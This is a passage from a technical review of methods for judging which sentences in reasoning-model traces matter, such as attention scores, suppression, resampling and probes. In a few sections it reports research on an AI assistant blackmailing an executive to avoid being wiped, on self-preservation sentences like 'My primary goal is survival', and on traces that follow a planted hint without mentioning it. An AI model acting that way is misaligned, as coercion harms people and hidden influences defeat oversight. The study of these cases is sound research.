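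The rate at which attention fades with distance seems to vary between models. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) inserted meaningless filler between a key insight in a trace and the final answer, then measured how strongly the answer attended to the insight. It used raw attention scores, taken before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, because that scaling shrinks every weight as the text gets longer. As filler was added, the score fell by 19.2 percent in the last layer of Qwen3-8B but by only 3.3 percent in the corresponding layer of Gemma-4-31B. In the legal cases, too, the model attended most to recent text.

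Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that position confounds their receiver-head analyses. They report that exploratory checks overturned none of their findings, but they published no figures from those checks. Without a partial correlation that controls for position, nobody can tell how much of the 0.22 correlation would remain.

Averaging attention over tokens creates a different bias. Suppose a 20-token sentence copies a number from an earlier 30-token calculation. One of its tokens puts a weight of 0.9 on the number, and the other tokens put no weight on the calculation, so the average over all 600 token pairs is 0.0015. If each of the 20 tokens also gives a total weight of 0.02 to a five-token remark such as "Let me check that", the average over those 100 pairs is 0.004. The remark then scores more than twice as high as the calculation, even though the sentence used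 the calculation's result.

Adding up attention weights instead of averaging them would favor long passages. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of distilled R1 models, warns that a long segment can collect more total attention just because it is long.

Punctuation may give short sentences a further advantage. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that information gathers at punctuation marks. *Think in Sentences* (2026) puts a special marker between sentences, and these markers drew much more attention than the average token. If full stops in an ordinary trace draw extra attention too, a five-token sentence gains more than a 30-token one, because the full stop makes up a fifth of its tokens.

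Some of the attention a sentence receives may reflect information from the sentences before it. Earlier layers have already mixed information from the preceding text into the representation of a full stop, so a head that attends to the full stop of sentence 42 may be picking up information from sentence 41.

### Attention sinks

An *attention sink* is a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its content. The first token of a text is the usual example. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes sinks in many families of models, which do not appear to share a single mechanism.

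An attention sink at the start of the text does little direct harm to the receiver-head score. The sink token comes before the user's question, so it isn't part of any sentence in the trace. It takes attention away from the trace, but no sentence gets credit for that attention.

Sinks inside the trace are more of a problem. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found them in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the main model from *Thought Anchors*. They had the model write reasoning traces on competition mathematics problems and looked for tokens whose internal representation had come to point in nearly the same direction as the first token's. These *secondary sinks* were mostly uninformative tokens, such as the digit "1". They behaved normally up to layer 22, then became sinks for 2 to 22 layers.

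A single attention sink could raise a sentence's score considerably. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains a sink that receives 5 percent of a head's attention from each later token, and the head spreads the rest evenly. For a token halfway through a 4,200-token trace, that sentence would get about six times as much average attention per token as any other.

A sink in the trace would also affect which heads count as receiver heads. Kurtosis is highest when a head concentrates its attention on one sentence, so the ranking could favor heads that attend to a single sink.

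Two facts fit this suspicion. Receiver heads in the Qwen model cluster in the later layers, where the secondary sinks are. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Bogdan and colleagues found no such clustering, and Wong and colleagues found no secondary sinks.

But sinks probably don't explain why plans and doubts score high on average. Wong and colleagues found 75 secondary sinks in 30 traces on one set of problems, or 2.5 per trace, and 214 in 500 traces on a larger set. The base-16 trace has at least six sentences with heavy attention. Digits also appear mostly in calculations, which are among the sentences with the lowest receiver-head scores. A sink could still put the wrong sentence at the top of a ranking, which matters to anyone looking for a single pivotal step.

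Nobody seems to have tested directly whether attention sinks affect receiver-head scores. Wong and colleagues did not compute those scores, and Bogdan and colleagues did not check their top sentences for sinks. The test would need little compute, because Wong and colleagues' method flags the sinks in one pass over the trace, and one could then recompute the scores without those tokens.

A sink can also matter to the network even when its content doesn't matter to the reasoning. Cunningham and Cirone found that the first token's value vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens, and that the model's predictions got steadily worse as they shrank that vector toward zero. They think the vector cancels noise that builds up from many small weights.

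Attention to distant text can be uninformative even when no sink is involved. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that some of this attention in Mistral-7B goes to tokens whose content the model doesn't need at that point, much as it would go to a sink.

### How stable the receiver heads are

The choice of heads doesn't seem to be mostly noise, which could have explained the low correlations on its own. The heads' kurtosis on one half of the problems correlates at 0.67 with their kurtosis on the other half. With the Spearman–Brown correction, this gives a reliability of about 0.80 for all ten problems.

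The sentence scores are steadier still. The top 16 heads agree with one another at 0.60 on average. The general form of the same correction estimates how closely an average over 16 heads would match an average over 16 others of the same kind:

reliability of an average over k heads = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The top 16 heads agree with one another at r = 0.60, which gives their average a repeatability of 0.96. Randomly chosen heads agree at 0.45, but an average over 16 of them still has a repeatability of 0.93.

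Receiver heads may agree with each other because they identify important sentences, as Bogdan and colleagues suggest, or because they share a bias toward short sentences or certain positions. The researchers don't report the correlation between resampling and the attention of random heads, which would be a useful comparison. If it were also close to 0.22, selecting receiver heads would not improve agreement with resampling.

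The number of heads in the score (16, 32 or 64, depending on the analysis) probably matters less. Adding heads should change the ranking of sentences little if the extra heads resemble the top 16. But picking the number after seeing the results, as the researchers did for the Llama model, makes differences between types of sentence look more certain than they are.

*Thought Anchors* uses the same twenty traces to pick the attention heads and to score the sentences. This can make attention look more concentrated than it would on new traces, but it can't directly inflate the correlation with resampling, because the selection uses only attention. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how models combine evidence over several rounds, avoids this problem by choosing the heads on one set of conversations and measuring attention on another.

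Kurtosis depends on the length of the trace. A head that gives all its distant attention to one sentence has a kurtosis of about 18 in a trace of 20 sentences and about 142 in a trace of 144. Long traces can therefore dominate an average over traces, and comparing kurtosis between models whose traces differ in length is unreliable. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* acknowledges this problem and notes that kurtosis also changes with how the software splits a trace into sentences. It counted the top 1 percent of heads in each model as receiver heads, a rule that guarantees some in every model, and found 12 in the reasoning model and 3 in the non-reasoning model.

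The comparison with a base model avoids most of these problems, because both models read the same sentences in the same positions. The Qwen reasoning model gave the highest-ranked sentences 1.8 times as much attention as its base model did, and gave low-ranked sentences less. This is the best evidence that training for reasoning concentrates attention on particular sentences. But the difference did not appear in the Llama model, and Bogdan and colleagues call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous".

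Secondary sinks probably don't account for the difference either. Wong and colleagues found similar numbers in the base model Qwen2.5-14B (87) and the reasoning model (75) on the same 30 traces. The sinks might still be stronger after reasoning training, as the paper reports for some other models.

### Removing the receiver heads

When Bogdan and colleagues switched off the 512 heads with the highest kurtosis, the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH problems fell from 64.1 to 27.7 percent. Switching off 512 control heads lowered it to 37.3 percent. The model attempted each problem sixteen times, and an attempt that produced no answer within 16,384 tokens counted as wrong.

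Many receiver heads are in late layers, and removing late heads might do more damage than removing early ones regardless of what the heads do. The researchers therefore matched the control heads to the receiver heads layer by layer. With 512 heads removed, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.02), even when unfinished attempts were excluded. With 256 removed there was little difference, and with 128 removed neither group had a clear effect.

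Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but most of the damage from removing them doesn't come from their being receiver heads. Removing the 512 control heads lowered accuracy by 26.8 points, about three quarters of the 36.4 points lost without the receiver heads. The control set had to include some receiver heads, because in some late layers more than half of the heads were among the top 512. This overlap would tend to make the difference look smaller than it is.

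Other parts of the network may also have compensated for the missing heads. *The Hydra Effect* found that when researchers switch off one layer of attention heads, a later layer can take over its function. The lack of a clear effect at 128 heads therefore doesn't show that the model wasn't using them. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in the text, where a long trace gives the model many chances to correct its errors.

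The result may also depend on what replaces a removed head's output, which the researchers don't specify. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that methods vary and that there is no consensus on the best one. In a small experiment posted on a forum, *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, setting one head's output to zero cut the activity of an internal feature by 57 percent, while replacing the output with the head's average raised it by 7 percent.

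Even a clean result from switching off heads would be evidence about the heads, not about the sentences they attend to. Switching off a head removes everything it does, including any attention to nearby text or sinks. The answer could depend on a head's attention to nearby text even if the few distant sentences that give the head high kurtosis don't affect the answer.

The blog experiment that recalculated counterfactual importance after removing the receiver heads comes closer to testing the sentences. Importance was higher for plans and lower for calculations, a result the author considers specific to those heads.

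But plans also became more important when random heads were removed. This may be because a damaged model is worse at recovering from a bad plan, so its answer depends more on the plan it starts with. That would happen whichever heads were missing, so it would not show whether receiver heads carry the influence of plans to later text.

The experiment is also too small to separate these explanations. If the filter on meaning discards half of the 12 rollouts and the model reaches a given answer half the time, an estimate from the remaining six has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Both kinds of removal lengthened the stretches of consecutive sentences with almost no importance, which looks more like general damage to the model than the loss of a particular route between sentences.

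## When do the interventions themselves mislead?

A low correlation between attention and a causal test could come from errors in the test. Suppression and resampling are closer than attention weights to what people mean by influence, but both can overestimate or underestimate a sentence's influence. Some of these errors lower agreement with attention, and others raise it for reasons unrelated to how the model reasons.

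### Blocking a sentence disturbs the model

Suppression hides one sentence but keeps the later text that responds to it. In the ticket example, blocking "So five tickets cost 60 euros" leaves the model reading "With the 5-euro booking fee, that makes 65" with nothing for "that" to refer to. The predictions then change partly because the model has lost the number 60 and partly because the text no longer makes sense, and the KL divergence combines the two effects. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the method gives the model inputs unlike those it normally processes.

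The paper defends suppression by noting that its scores correlate with those from resampling, which hides nothing from the model. But the correlation is only 0.20, so much of the variation in the suppression scores could still come from the disturbance that suppression causes.

Some of the disturbance grows with the attention a sentence receives. After the block, each head spreads the hidden sentence's weight over the remaining tokens so that the weights still add up to 1. If the head gave the sentence 5 percent of its attention, the other weights rise by about 5 percent. If it gave the sentence 40 percent, they rise by 67 percent, and later layers may receive an output far outside their usual range. This happens even if the sentence contained nothing useful, so a sentence with an attention sink could score high on both attention and suppression because of the sink alone.

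This fault raises agreement with attention, yet the published correlation between the receiver-head score and suppression is only 0.19. The two may therefore agree even less about which sentences carry information.

Sentence length probably lowers the agreement between suppression and receiver-head scores. Hiding 30 tokens removes more context than hiding five, so long sentences should tend to score higher on suppression, whereas the receiver-head score averages over tokens and favors short ones. A partial correlation that controls for length would show how much length affects the agreement.

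An experiment by Macar and colleagues suggests that unnatural text does not always exaggerate effects, and that researchers therefore can't treat suppression scores as upper limits. The team inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into traces, and compared the text just before and just after each insertion. Some of the sentences were out of place because they were handwritten, came from another model, or came from the same model in a different context. The rest were sentences the model produced when resampled at that point. The table shows how often the insertion had no effect on the text that followed.

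| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect, blackmail scenario | No effect, MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 22.5% |
| Same model, resampled at that point | 11.4% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored out-of-place sentences more than twice as often as sentences it had written itself. In mathematics, it ignored its own sentences most often and handwritten ones least. Macar and colleagues suggest the reason is that a correction to a calculation depends less on context. Unnatural text can therefore make an effect look too small in one setting and too large in another.

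One possible safeguard is to check how plausible the altered text is. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* looked for the smallest set of steps from which a model could still answer correctly, and required the shortened text to remain fairly probable according to the model. Making this requirement much stricter enlarged the set, but the extra steps weren't essential to the answer and only kept the text close to what the model would normally write. Suppression has no such check, so it can count steps like these as important.

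### Deleting a sentence is not the same as masking it

JeaniceK and colleagues deleted sentences from the legal traces because that was simpler than masking them, and they say the two methods differ only in the position of the later tokens. Llama models represent position through the distance between tokens, so deleting a 25-token sentence moves everything before it 25 tokens closer to everything after it. That hardly matters for passages 1,000 tokens apart, but it can matter near the deleted sentence.

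Masking and deletion also differ in how the model starts the next sentence, because it predicts the first word from the token just before it. Under masking, that token is still the end of the blocked sentence. After deletion, it is the end of the sentence before the deleted one, so the model has to predict the next sentence across a gap in the text.

Deletion should therefore exaggerate how much each sentence depends on its immediate neighbor. This may partly explain why neighboring sentences had the strongest links in the legal cases. Attention also favors recent text, so deletion would raise agreement with attention in any comparison that includes neighboring sentences. The averages in *Thought Anchors* skip the nearest sentences, so they would mostly avoid the problem.

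### Copied wording looks like dependence

The link from sentence 3 to sentence 19 in the legal study comes from the case of Steven Brooks, who had 47 grams of cocaine. Sentence 3 says that the threshold for rebutting a claim of personal use is 28 grams and that Brooks exceeds it. Sentence 19 says that the amount is above the threshold and that the paraphernalia points to distribution. Both sentences start with "The prosecution says" and mention "the threshold".

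JeaniceK and colleagues suspect that *induction heads* cause some links like this one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current words and raises the probability of whatever came next there. When the model reaches "The prosecution" in sentence 19, such a head can find the same words in sentence 3 and make "says" more likely. Removing sentence 3 lowers that probability, so the KL divergence shows a change even if the argument in sentence 19 doesn't need sentence 3.

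The logarithms in the suppression score make this worse, because they give more weight to the many small changes that repeated phrasing produces than to a single large one.

The link between sentences 3 and 19 could still be partly real, since sentence 19 repeats the conclusion of sentence 3. But the indictment also gives both the amount and the threshold, so the model could have drawn the conclusion directly from the indictment. Paraphrasing sentence 3 would help to settle this. If the link disappeared, it probably depended on the sentence's wording.

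Copying works through attention, so a head that copies from sentence 3 attends to it at the positions where deleting it has an effect. This raises agreement between suppression and attention averaged over all heads. It probably does less for the receiver-head score, because an induction head attends to whichever earlier passage matches the current words, while a receiver head keeps attending to the same few sentences. Copying should lower agreement between suppression and resampling, because resampling compares later sentences by meaning and is less sensitive to exact phrasing.

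### Repeated facts hide each other

Four sentences in the base-16 trace give the same decimal value. Suppose blocking all four changed the predictions for a later sentence by a KL divergence of 2.0, but blocking any one changed them by only 0.02. Suppression would then rate each sentence as unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't fully handle cases like this, where any one of several causes is sufficient.

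JeaniceK and colleagues ran into the same problem when they deleted facts from the indictment instead of the trace. The sentences that changed most were those that restated the deleted fact. Even the apparent links to sentences further into the trace turned out to be restatements. To see what the model infers from a fact, they would have had to remove it along with all its restatements, but they ran out of time.

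Repeating a fact lowers the agreement between attention scores and suppression tests. A later sentence that needs the number might divide its attention evenly among the four copies, giving each a quarter of what a single copy would get. In the invented example, suppressing one copy has only a hundredth of the effect of suppressing all four. Each copy would then look moderately important by attention but negligible by suppression.

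*Reasoning Models Know What's Important* tested directly how much single steps matter. The researchers took correct traces from five models on competition mathematics problems, changed one step and left the others alone. They did this in four ways:

- They deleted the step.
- They replaced it with filler ("Let me think..."), padded to the same number of tokens.
- They had another model paraphrase it.
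- They replaced the model's internal activity on the step with its average activity when the same step appeared in ten unrelated traces.

The test measured how often the model gave the right answer when made to answer immediately. In the vast majority of cases, none of the four changes had a meaningful effect. Their effects were also highly correlated and didn't distinguish one type of step from another.

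The researchers blame redundancy, and their other results support this explanation. When they removed steps in groups, they could discard roughly 70 to 80 percent of the steps up to the point where the model could first answer, and the model still got at least four out of five attempts right. This is strong evidence that the model can do without much of a trace, but it doesn't show that a discarded step had no influence when the model wrote the original trace, because the content of the remaining steps may depend on it.

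The test could also easily miss moderate effects, because with only five answers per condition, the success rate moves in steps of 20 percentage points.

A finer measure in the same experiment tracked how much each change altered the model's internal activity during later steps. The effects of the four changes were again correlated across steps. A step that caused a large disturbance when deleted tended to cause a large one when paraphrased, even though a paraphrase keeps the meaning. Deletion and filler generally caused larger disturbances than the other two changes. So part of a deletion's effect reflects how sensitive the later text is to *any* change at that point, and only the excess over a paraphrase's effect reflects lost meaning. The suppression scores in *Thought Anchors* have no paraphrase baseline. Subtracting one would be a sensible improvement, although it would require writing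 and scoring a paraphrase of every sentence.

Blocking groups of sentences would get around redundancy but would need far more computation. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, so blocking every pair would take 10,296 readings of the trace instead of 144, and would still miss a fact with four copies.

### Other parts of the network compensate

Redundancy also exists inside the network. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied ordinary language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They calculated how much each attention head's output directly raised the model's score for the correct next token. Then, one head at a time, they replaced that output with the one the head gave on unrelated text and measured how far the score fell. If the head had contributed 0.5 and the score fell by only 0.2, later parts of the network had made up for the other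 0.3.

They found this *self-repair* for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete, and for the same head, the amount of repair varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted better without the head.

Possibly 30 percent of the repair comes from how the network scales its activity. Before the final prediction, the network divides its accumulated activity by a number that reflects the activity's size. Removing a head usually reduces the total, so the divisor shrinks and everything else contributes more. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in 91 percent of cases when the researchers replaced the head's output with output from other text, and in every case when they set it to zero.

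Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair hides the importance of the components that other measures rate as critical. It may also distort suppression, because blocking a sentence changes the output of many heads at once, and that output still goes through the same division in layer normalization. Nobody seems to have measured self-repair under suppression, and Rushing and Nanda studied heads in models that don't write reasoning traces. But if the repair is as erratic under suppression, it should add noise to the suppression scores and lower their agreement with attention.

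### Resampling with too few real alternatives

Resampling shows the model only text it could have written, so it avoids the disturbance that suppression causes. Its errors come from the number of rollouts and how researchers sort them.

Counterfactual importance is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so chance differences between two sets of rollouts push the score up instead of cancelling out. Suppose a sentence has no effect and the model reaches a given answer half the time. If 70 replacements pass the filter on meaning, the sentence will still score about 0.012 on average, as much as a real shift of about 8 percentage points in how often the model reaches that answer. If only 10 pass, it will score about 0.06, as much as a shift of about 17 points. This bias is a good reason to distrust scores based on fewer than about ten replacements, as Bogdan and colleagues warn.

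The inflation is greatest for sentences that are hard to replace with something different. In mathematics these are mostly calculations, which get little attention from receiver heads, so this noise systematically lowers agreement with attention. The usual correction for noise can't remove that effect.

The filter may cause the opposite error. It compares sentences one at a time, without their context, and *Reasoning Models Know What's Important* argues that methods of this kind can miss what makes a step matter. In the page-number trace, for example, a replacement for "So, the difference is 187 - 98 = 89" might make an arithmetic slip and give 79. It would share nearly all its wording with the original, so the filter may well discard it as a paraphrase. But such replacements would show how much the calculation matters. Discarding them keeps the causal scores of calculations low. Attention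 also gives calculations low scores, so the filter's error raises agreement between the two measures.

The cutoff is also arbitrary. Like Bogdan and colleagues, Macar and colleagues set it at the median similarity in their data, but they used a different embedding model and different traces, so "different in meaning" is not the same standard in the two studies. Recomputing the scores at a few other cutoffs would show how much the rankings depend on the choice, and it would need no new rollouts.

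A replacement that passes the filter may still not be the alternative a reader has in mind. Bogdan and colleagues found that when the model resampled an expression of uncertainty, it usually wrote another one, whereas it more often replaced plans and recalled facts with other types of sentence. The score for a doubt therefore largely reflects the effect of doubting one thing rather than another, and may understate the effect of having doubts at all. Since receiver heads attend heavily to doubts, such an understatement would lower the agreement between attention scores and causal tests.

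Macar and colleagues reduced the noise by pooling across traces when they studied how a model screens job applicants. Instead of sampling 100 rollouts from each sentence of one trace, they generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences from different traces into clusters. The largest effect they list is a rise of 7.5 percentage points in the chance of an interview, after the model wrote that the question was whether to interview the candidate. The largest drop, 5.9 points, followed the remark that a candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish. With 100 rollouts on each side, the standard error of a difference is about 7 points, so the usual method could hardly have detected either effect. However, the pooled scores apply to kinds of sentences, so they can't rank the steps of a single trace.

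### Ideas that come back

Ordinary resampling underestimates how much an idea matters when the model returns to it later in the rollout. Macar and colleagues studied this in the blackmail scenario, where an AI assistant called Alex learns from company emails that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. They collected twenty traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and sampled 100 rollouts from each sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

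To find out which ideas return, the researchers used a repeated procedure:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the original.
3. If the similarity is above the cutoff, cut the text just before that sentence and let the model continue again.
4. Stop when the new text contains no close match.

An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance, which measures the effect once the idea is gone, was about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points from an even split. Plans were harder to remove and had larger effects, so they stood out on this measure, though they hadn't on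 ordinary counterfactual importance.

Scores of 0.001 to 0.003 are smaller than chance alone would produce, since two sets of 100 rollouts from an even split differ by about 0.01 on average. Either the estimates pooled many more rollouts, or the outcome was nearly settled wherever these sentences appeared, in which case no sentence there could have scored high. The high scores for plans may also be partly built into the measure, because removing every sentence that plans to threaten Kyle comes close to removing the threat itself.

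The finding about self-preservation has independent support, though. Macar and colleagues also inserted such sentences into traces, both handwritten and resampled, and the rate of blackmail hardly changed. The threat of being wiped could still play a role, because the emails announcing the wipe remain in the prompt however the trace is edited. Macar and colleagues don't consider their result definitive on this point.

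Ordinary resampling should agree less with attention when a removed idea returns later in the reasoning, because the return pulls the idea's score toward zero while attention to the original sentence stays the same. Repeated resampling might improve agreement in mathematics by raising the scores of plans, which already receive heavy attention. It might also raise the scores of calculations, which don't, and that would lower agreement. Macar and colleagues didn't compute attention scores, so these are guesses.

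Repeated resampling still removes only one idea at a time, and some influence isn't contained in any single sentence. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favors option B. They picked forty traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the questions and gave the model progressively more sentences from the start of each trace.

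The hinted answer became more common as the copied portion grew, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have worked through many small choices. For instance, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often in hinted traces. In a trace like this, every sentence has a small effect, so a ranking of sentences by resampling would mostly reflect noise and agree poorly with attention.

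## Can a cheaper score stand in for an intervention?

Resampling every sentence of a trace takes millions of tokens, so researchers have looked for scores that rank the sentences similarly with far less computation. Several groups have tested such scores by removing the highest- or lowest-ranked steps and recording how the model's predictions change.

### Perturbation curves

A *perturbation curve* tests a ranking of reasoning steps by removing them in order. The researcher chooses a later step as the target, removes the highest-ranked earlier step, then the top two, then the top three, and records each time how much less probable the target has become. If the ranking is good, the curve rises quickly because the steps that matter most are removed first. The area under the curve summarizes the result in one number.

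The table compares two invented rankings of the same three steps. Each value is the drop in the target's log probability, averaged over its tokens.

| Steps removed | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Top two | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| All three | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Area under the curve | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Both curves end at 1.2 because by then the same three steps are missing. Ranking A has the larger area because it puts the step with the most effect first.

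Wei and colleagues remove up to 20 percent of the text units before each part of the model's output, draw a curve for that part, and average the curves for each trace. The number of times the model reads the text grows with the square of the trace's length, so they merge the steps of long traces until at most 100 remain. The test takes more computation than any of the scores they compare it with.

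### How AttriCoT works

Wei and colleagues used these curves to evaluate AttriCoT, their own method. They divide the prompt, the trace and the final answer into units, splitting the trace at blank lines. AttriCoT then has three stages:

1. Delete one unit, keep the rest, and have the model read the shortened text. Repeat this for every unit.
2. Record the log probability of each later unit, averaged over its tokens.
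3. For each later unit, fit a linear model that predicts this log probability from which earlier units are present. The coefficient of an earlier unit is its importance score.

When units are deleted one at a time, the third stage, fitting the linear model, adds no information. The model has as many coefficients as there are distinct observations, so it fits them perfectly, and each coefficient is the drop in log probability when that unit is missing. The fitting matters only in a second version, which also deletes randomly chosen pairs and needs twice the computation.

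The pairs could help when a trace repeats a fact, but a linear model adds effects, so it can't represent one copy replacing another.

AttriCoT needs about as much computation as attention suppression. It differs mainly in using only the probability of the text the model wrote.

### AttriCoT against the alternatives

Wei and colleagues tested four open reasoning models, including both models from *Thought Anchors*, on five sets of questions covering school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. The table gives the areas for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on GSM8K, the school arithmetic set.

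| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| AttriCoT, with pairs | 218.6 |
| AttriCoT, single deletions | 216.7 |
| Suppression, without the logarithm | 181.8 |
| Suppression, with the logarithm | 169.5 |
| Best language model asked to rank the units | 153.5 |
| Attention edit in one layer, after training | 111.4 |
| Attention edit in one layer, untrained | 87.4 |

AttriCoT came first in nearly every other combination of model and question set. The exception was Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, where suppression scored 292.4 and the better version of AttriCoT scored 291.9, a gap well within the margin of error.

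Wei and colleagues got the suppression results from their own adaptation of the *Thought Anchors* code, which deletes each sentence instead of blocking attention to it. They noticed that the original code doesn't take the logarithm of the KL divergences, although the paper describes one. The published correlations for suppression may therefore come from either version. The version without the logarithm did better on all four models. For Qwen3-8B, the area was 161.3 without it and 98.5 with it.

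The language models did fairly well given that they see only text. The best was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model with the same architecture as the model that wrote the traces. It beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, whose best score was 142.6. The prompts for both results included a worked example from AttriCoT's own output. Without the example, the Qwen model scored 147.3.

### Why the comparison favors AttriCoT

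The first point of each curve shows how much the target's log probability falls when the top-ranked unit is deleted. AttriCoT ranks units by this quantity, so no other ranking can beat it at that point. Another ranking could still beat it further along the curve.

Suppression is at a disadvantage because KL divergence doesn't show whether deleting a unit makes the target more or less probable. Suppression can therefore rank a unit near the top even when deleting it makes the target more probable, which lowers the curve.

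AttriCoT's win therefore shows that it predicts the effects of deletion better than the other methods. Deleting a sentence leaves the later text in place, so the curves reflect the sentence's direct effects and the disturbance from the missing text. In the base-16 trace, the sentence that proposes the decimal conversion would probably score low under deletion, because most of its influence seems to be indirect. A resampling score could rank that sentence correctly and still do badly on these curves.

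The comparison also lacks a lower baseline. AttriCoT's scores fall steeply over the first few steps of distance and then level off, so a ranking that put the most recent units first might do well. Wei and colleagues don't report an area for such a ranking or for a random one, which makes it hard to tell whether 87.4 is better than guessing.

The bottom two rows of the table report the results of an intervention, not of attention scores. The shortcut sets a unit's attention weights to zero in a single layer, rescales the others and passes the result almost directly to the model's final output, skipping any layers in between. It requires only one full reading of the text, plus a small calculation for each unit.

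The result depends heavily on the layer. The untrained shortcut's area ranged from 49.1 to 87.4 across the five layers that Wei and colleagues tried in the Qwen model, and the table shows the best of these. They also trained the shortcut on ten examples to imitate AttriCoT's measurements, but this improved the best result for only one of the four models.

The poor results show that removing a unit's attention in one layer is only a rough approximation of removing the unit. Wei and colleagues didn't test a receiver-head score, so the results don't show how well one would do. Anyone with the attention weights could rank the units by them and draw the same kind of curves.

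### Predicting importance from internal activity

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important* trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones in correct solutions to competition mathematics problems.

They took the labels from gradients, which measure how sensitive the probability of a later step is to small changes in an earlier one. They traced the strongest influences backward from the step that reaches the answer. If the traced steps alone still led to the right answer, they labeled the other steps removable. They then tried to remove the traced steps one at a time, labeled the ones they had to keep as important, and left the rest unlabeled.

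The probe receives the model's activity in every layer, averaged over the tokens of a step. Across five models and two sets of problems, it classified 80 to 84 percent of the steps correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model, reached at most 60 percent from the text, even when it could read all the reasoning up to the answer.

The probe's accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when the models processed each step without the preceding reasoning. Simple properties of the text, such as a step's length or relative position, predicted much less than the probe did. Receiver-head scores, however, may partly reflect these properties.

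Probes also have a practical advantage over attention scores. A probe can flag a step as soon as the model has written it, because the activity on a step depends only on that step and the text before it. A receiver-head score can't be computed until the model has written later sentences, since it measures their attention to the step.

The accuracy figures are probably too high, however. The test included only clear-cut steps, because the doubtful ones had no label, and the researchers report the best accuracy each probe reached on the evaluation steps at any point in training. The labels also come from gradients inside the model, so a probe could be predicting the gradients rather than importance. The researchers repeated the test with other labels to control for this.

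A more serious question is how much the labels mean. The table shows how much of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's trace remained when the researchers removed steps in three different orders. A smaller share indicates a better order.

| Order of removal | HARP problems | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| By gradients | 28.1% | 27.8% |
| Random | 32.1% | 30.0% |
| By Gemini's ranking | 40.7% | 41.6% |

The gradient order did only slightly better than a random one. For another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the random order did better on HARP, with 24.1 percent remaining versus 26.3 percent for the gradient order. The random procedure had an advantage because it tried to remove every step and used much more computation. But if arbitrary orders leave sets of steps almost as small, a trace probably contains many different sets that suffice for the answer. Whether a step counts as "important" then depends partly on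 the order in which the researchers tried to remove the others.

The probes still have predictive value, and they take only one pass through the trace. But their labels reflect what the model needs in its input to answer immediately, which is closer to forced-answer importance than to resampling importance. A probe trained on resampling scores would be a more direct replacement for those scores.

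### Judging importance by reading

Du and colleagues tested whether the text alone is enough to identify the steps that matter under resampling. They mostly measured a step's importance as in the geometry example, by how much it changes the probability of reaching the trace's original answer.

For their main tests, they used Qwen3-1.7B with its long reasoning mode off. The model wrote ten solutions to each of 180 mathematics problems, and the researchers sampled 50 rollouts at every step. They called a step *consequential* if they were at least 95 percent sure it had shifted the probability by more than 10 points. To find these steps, they looked for lasting jumps in the probability along the trace, which makes better use of noisy estimates than testing each step separately.

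Only about 2 percent of the steps were consequential, so a judge that called every step unimportant would be right about 98 percent of the time. The researchers instead measured how many of a judge's top-ranked steps were consequential. They also estimated a *noise ceiling*, which no judge should be expected to exceed by much. It is the score that half of the rollouts achieve when used to predict labels computed from the other half.

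Four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, rated every step from −1 to 1. The best one did better than chance, but its score was about one-ninth of the ceiling overall and about one-sixth on a harder held-out set of problems.

Training the judges on resampling results helped a lot, but mainly for solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The table shows the share of consequential steps among the 0.5 percent that the trained judges ranked highest, on problems from the same sets as the training data.

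| Solutions that end in | Trained judges | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| The right answer | 8–16% | 72% |

The judges may have succeeded on wrong answers partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, which a judge can spot without understanding where the reasoning failed. In correct solutions, the judges did four to eight times better than chance, but at least five of every six steps they flagged most strongly were not consequential.

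Attention scores would have to beat these judges to be worth using for this purpose. Du and colleagues' test is a good way to evaluate them because, unlike the published correlations for receiver heads, it uses the effect on the final answer and focuses on the top of the ranking.

### Unlearning a step

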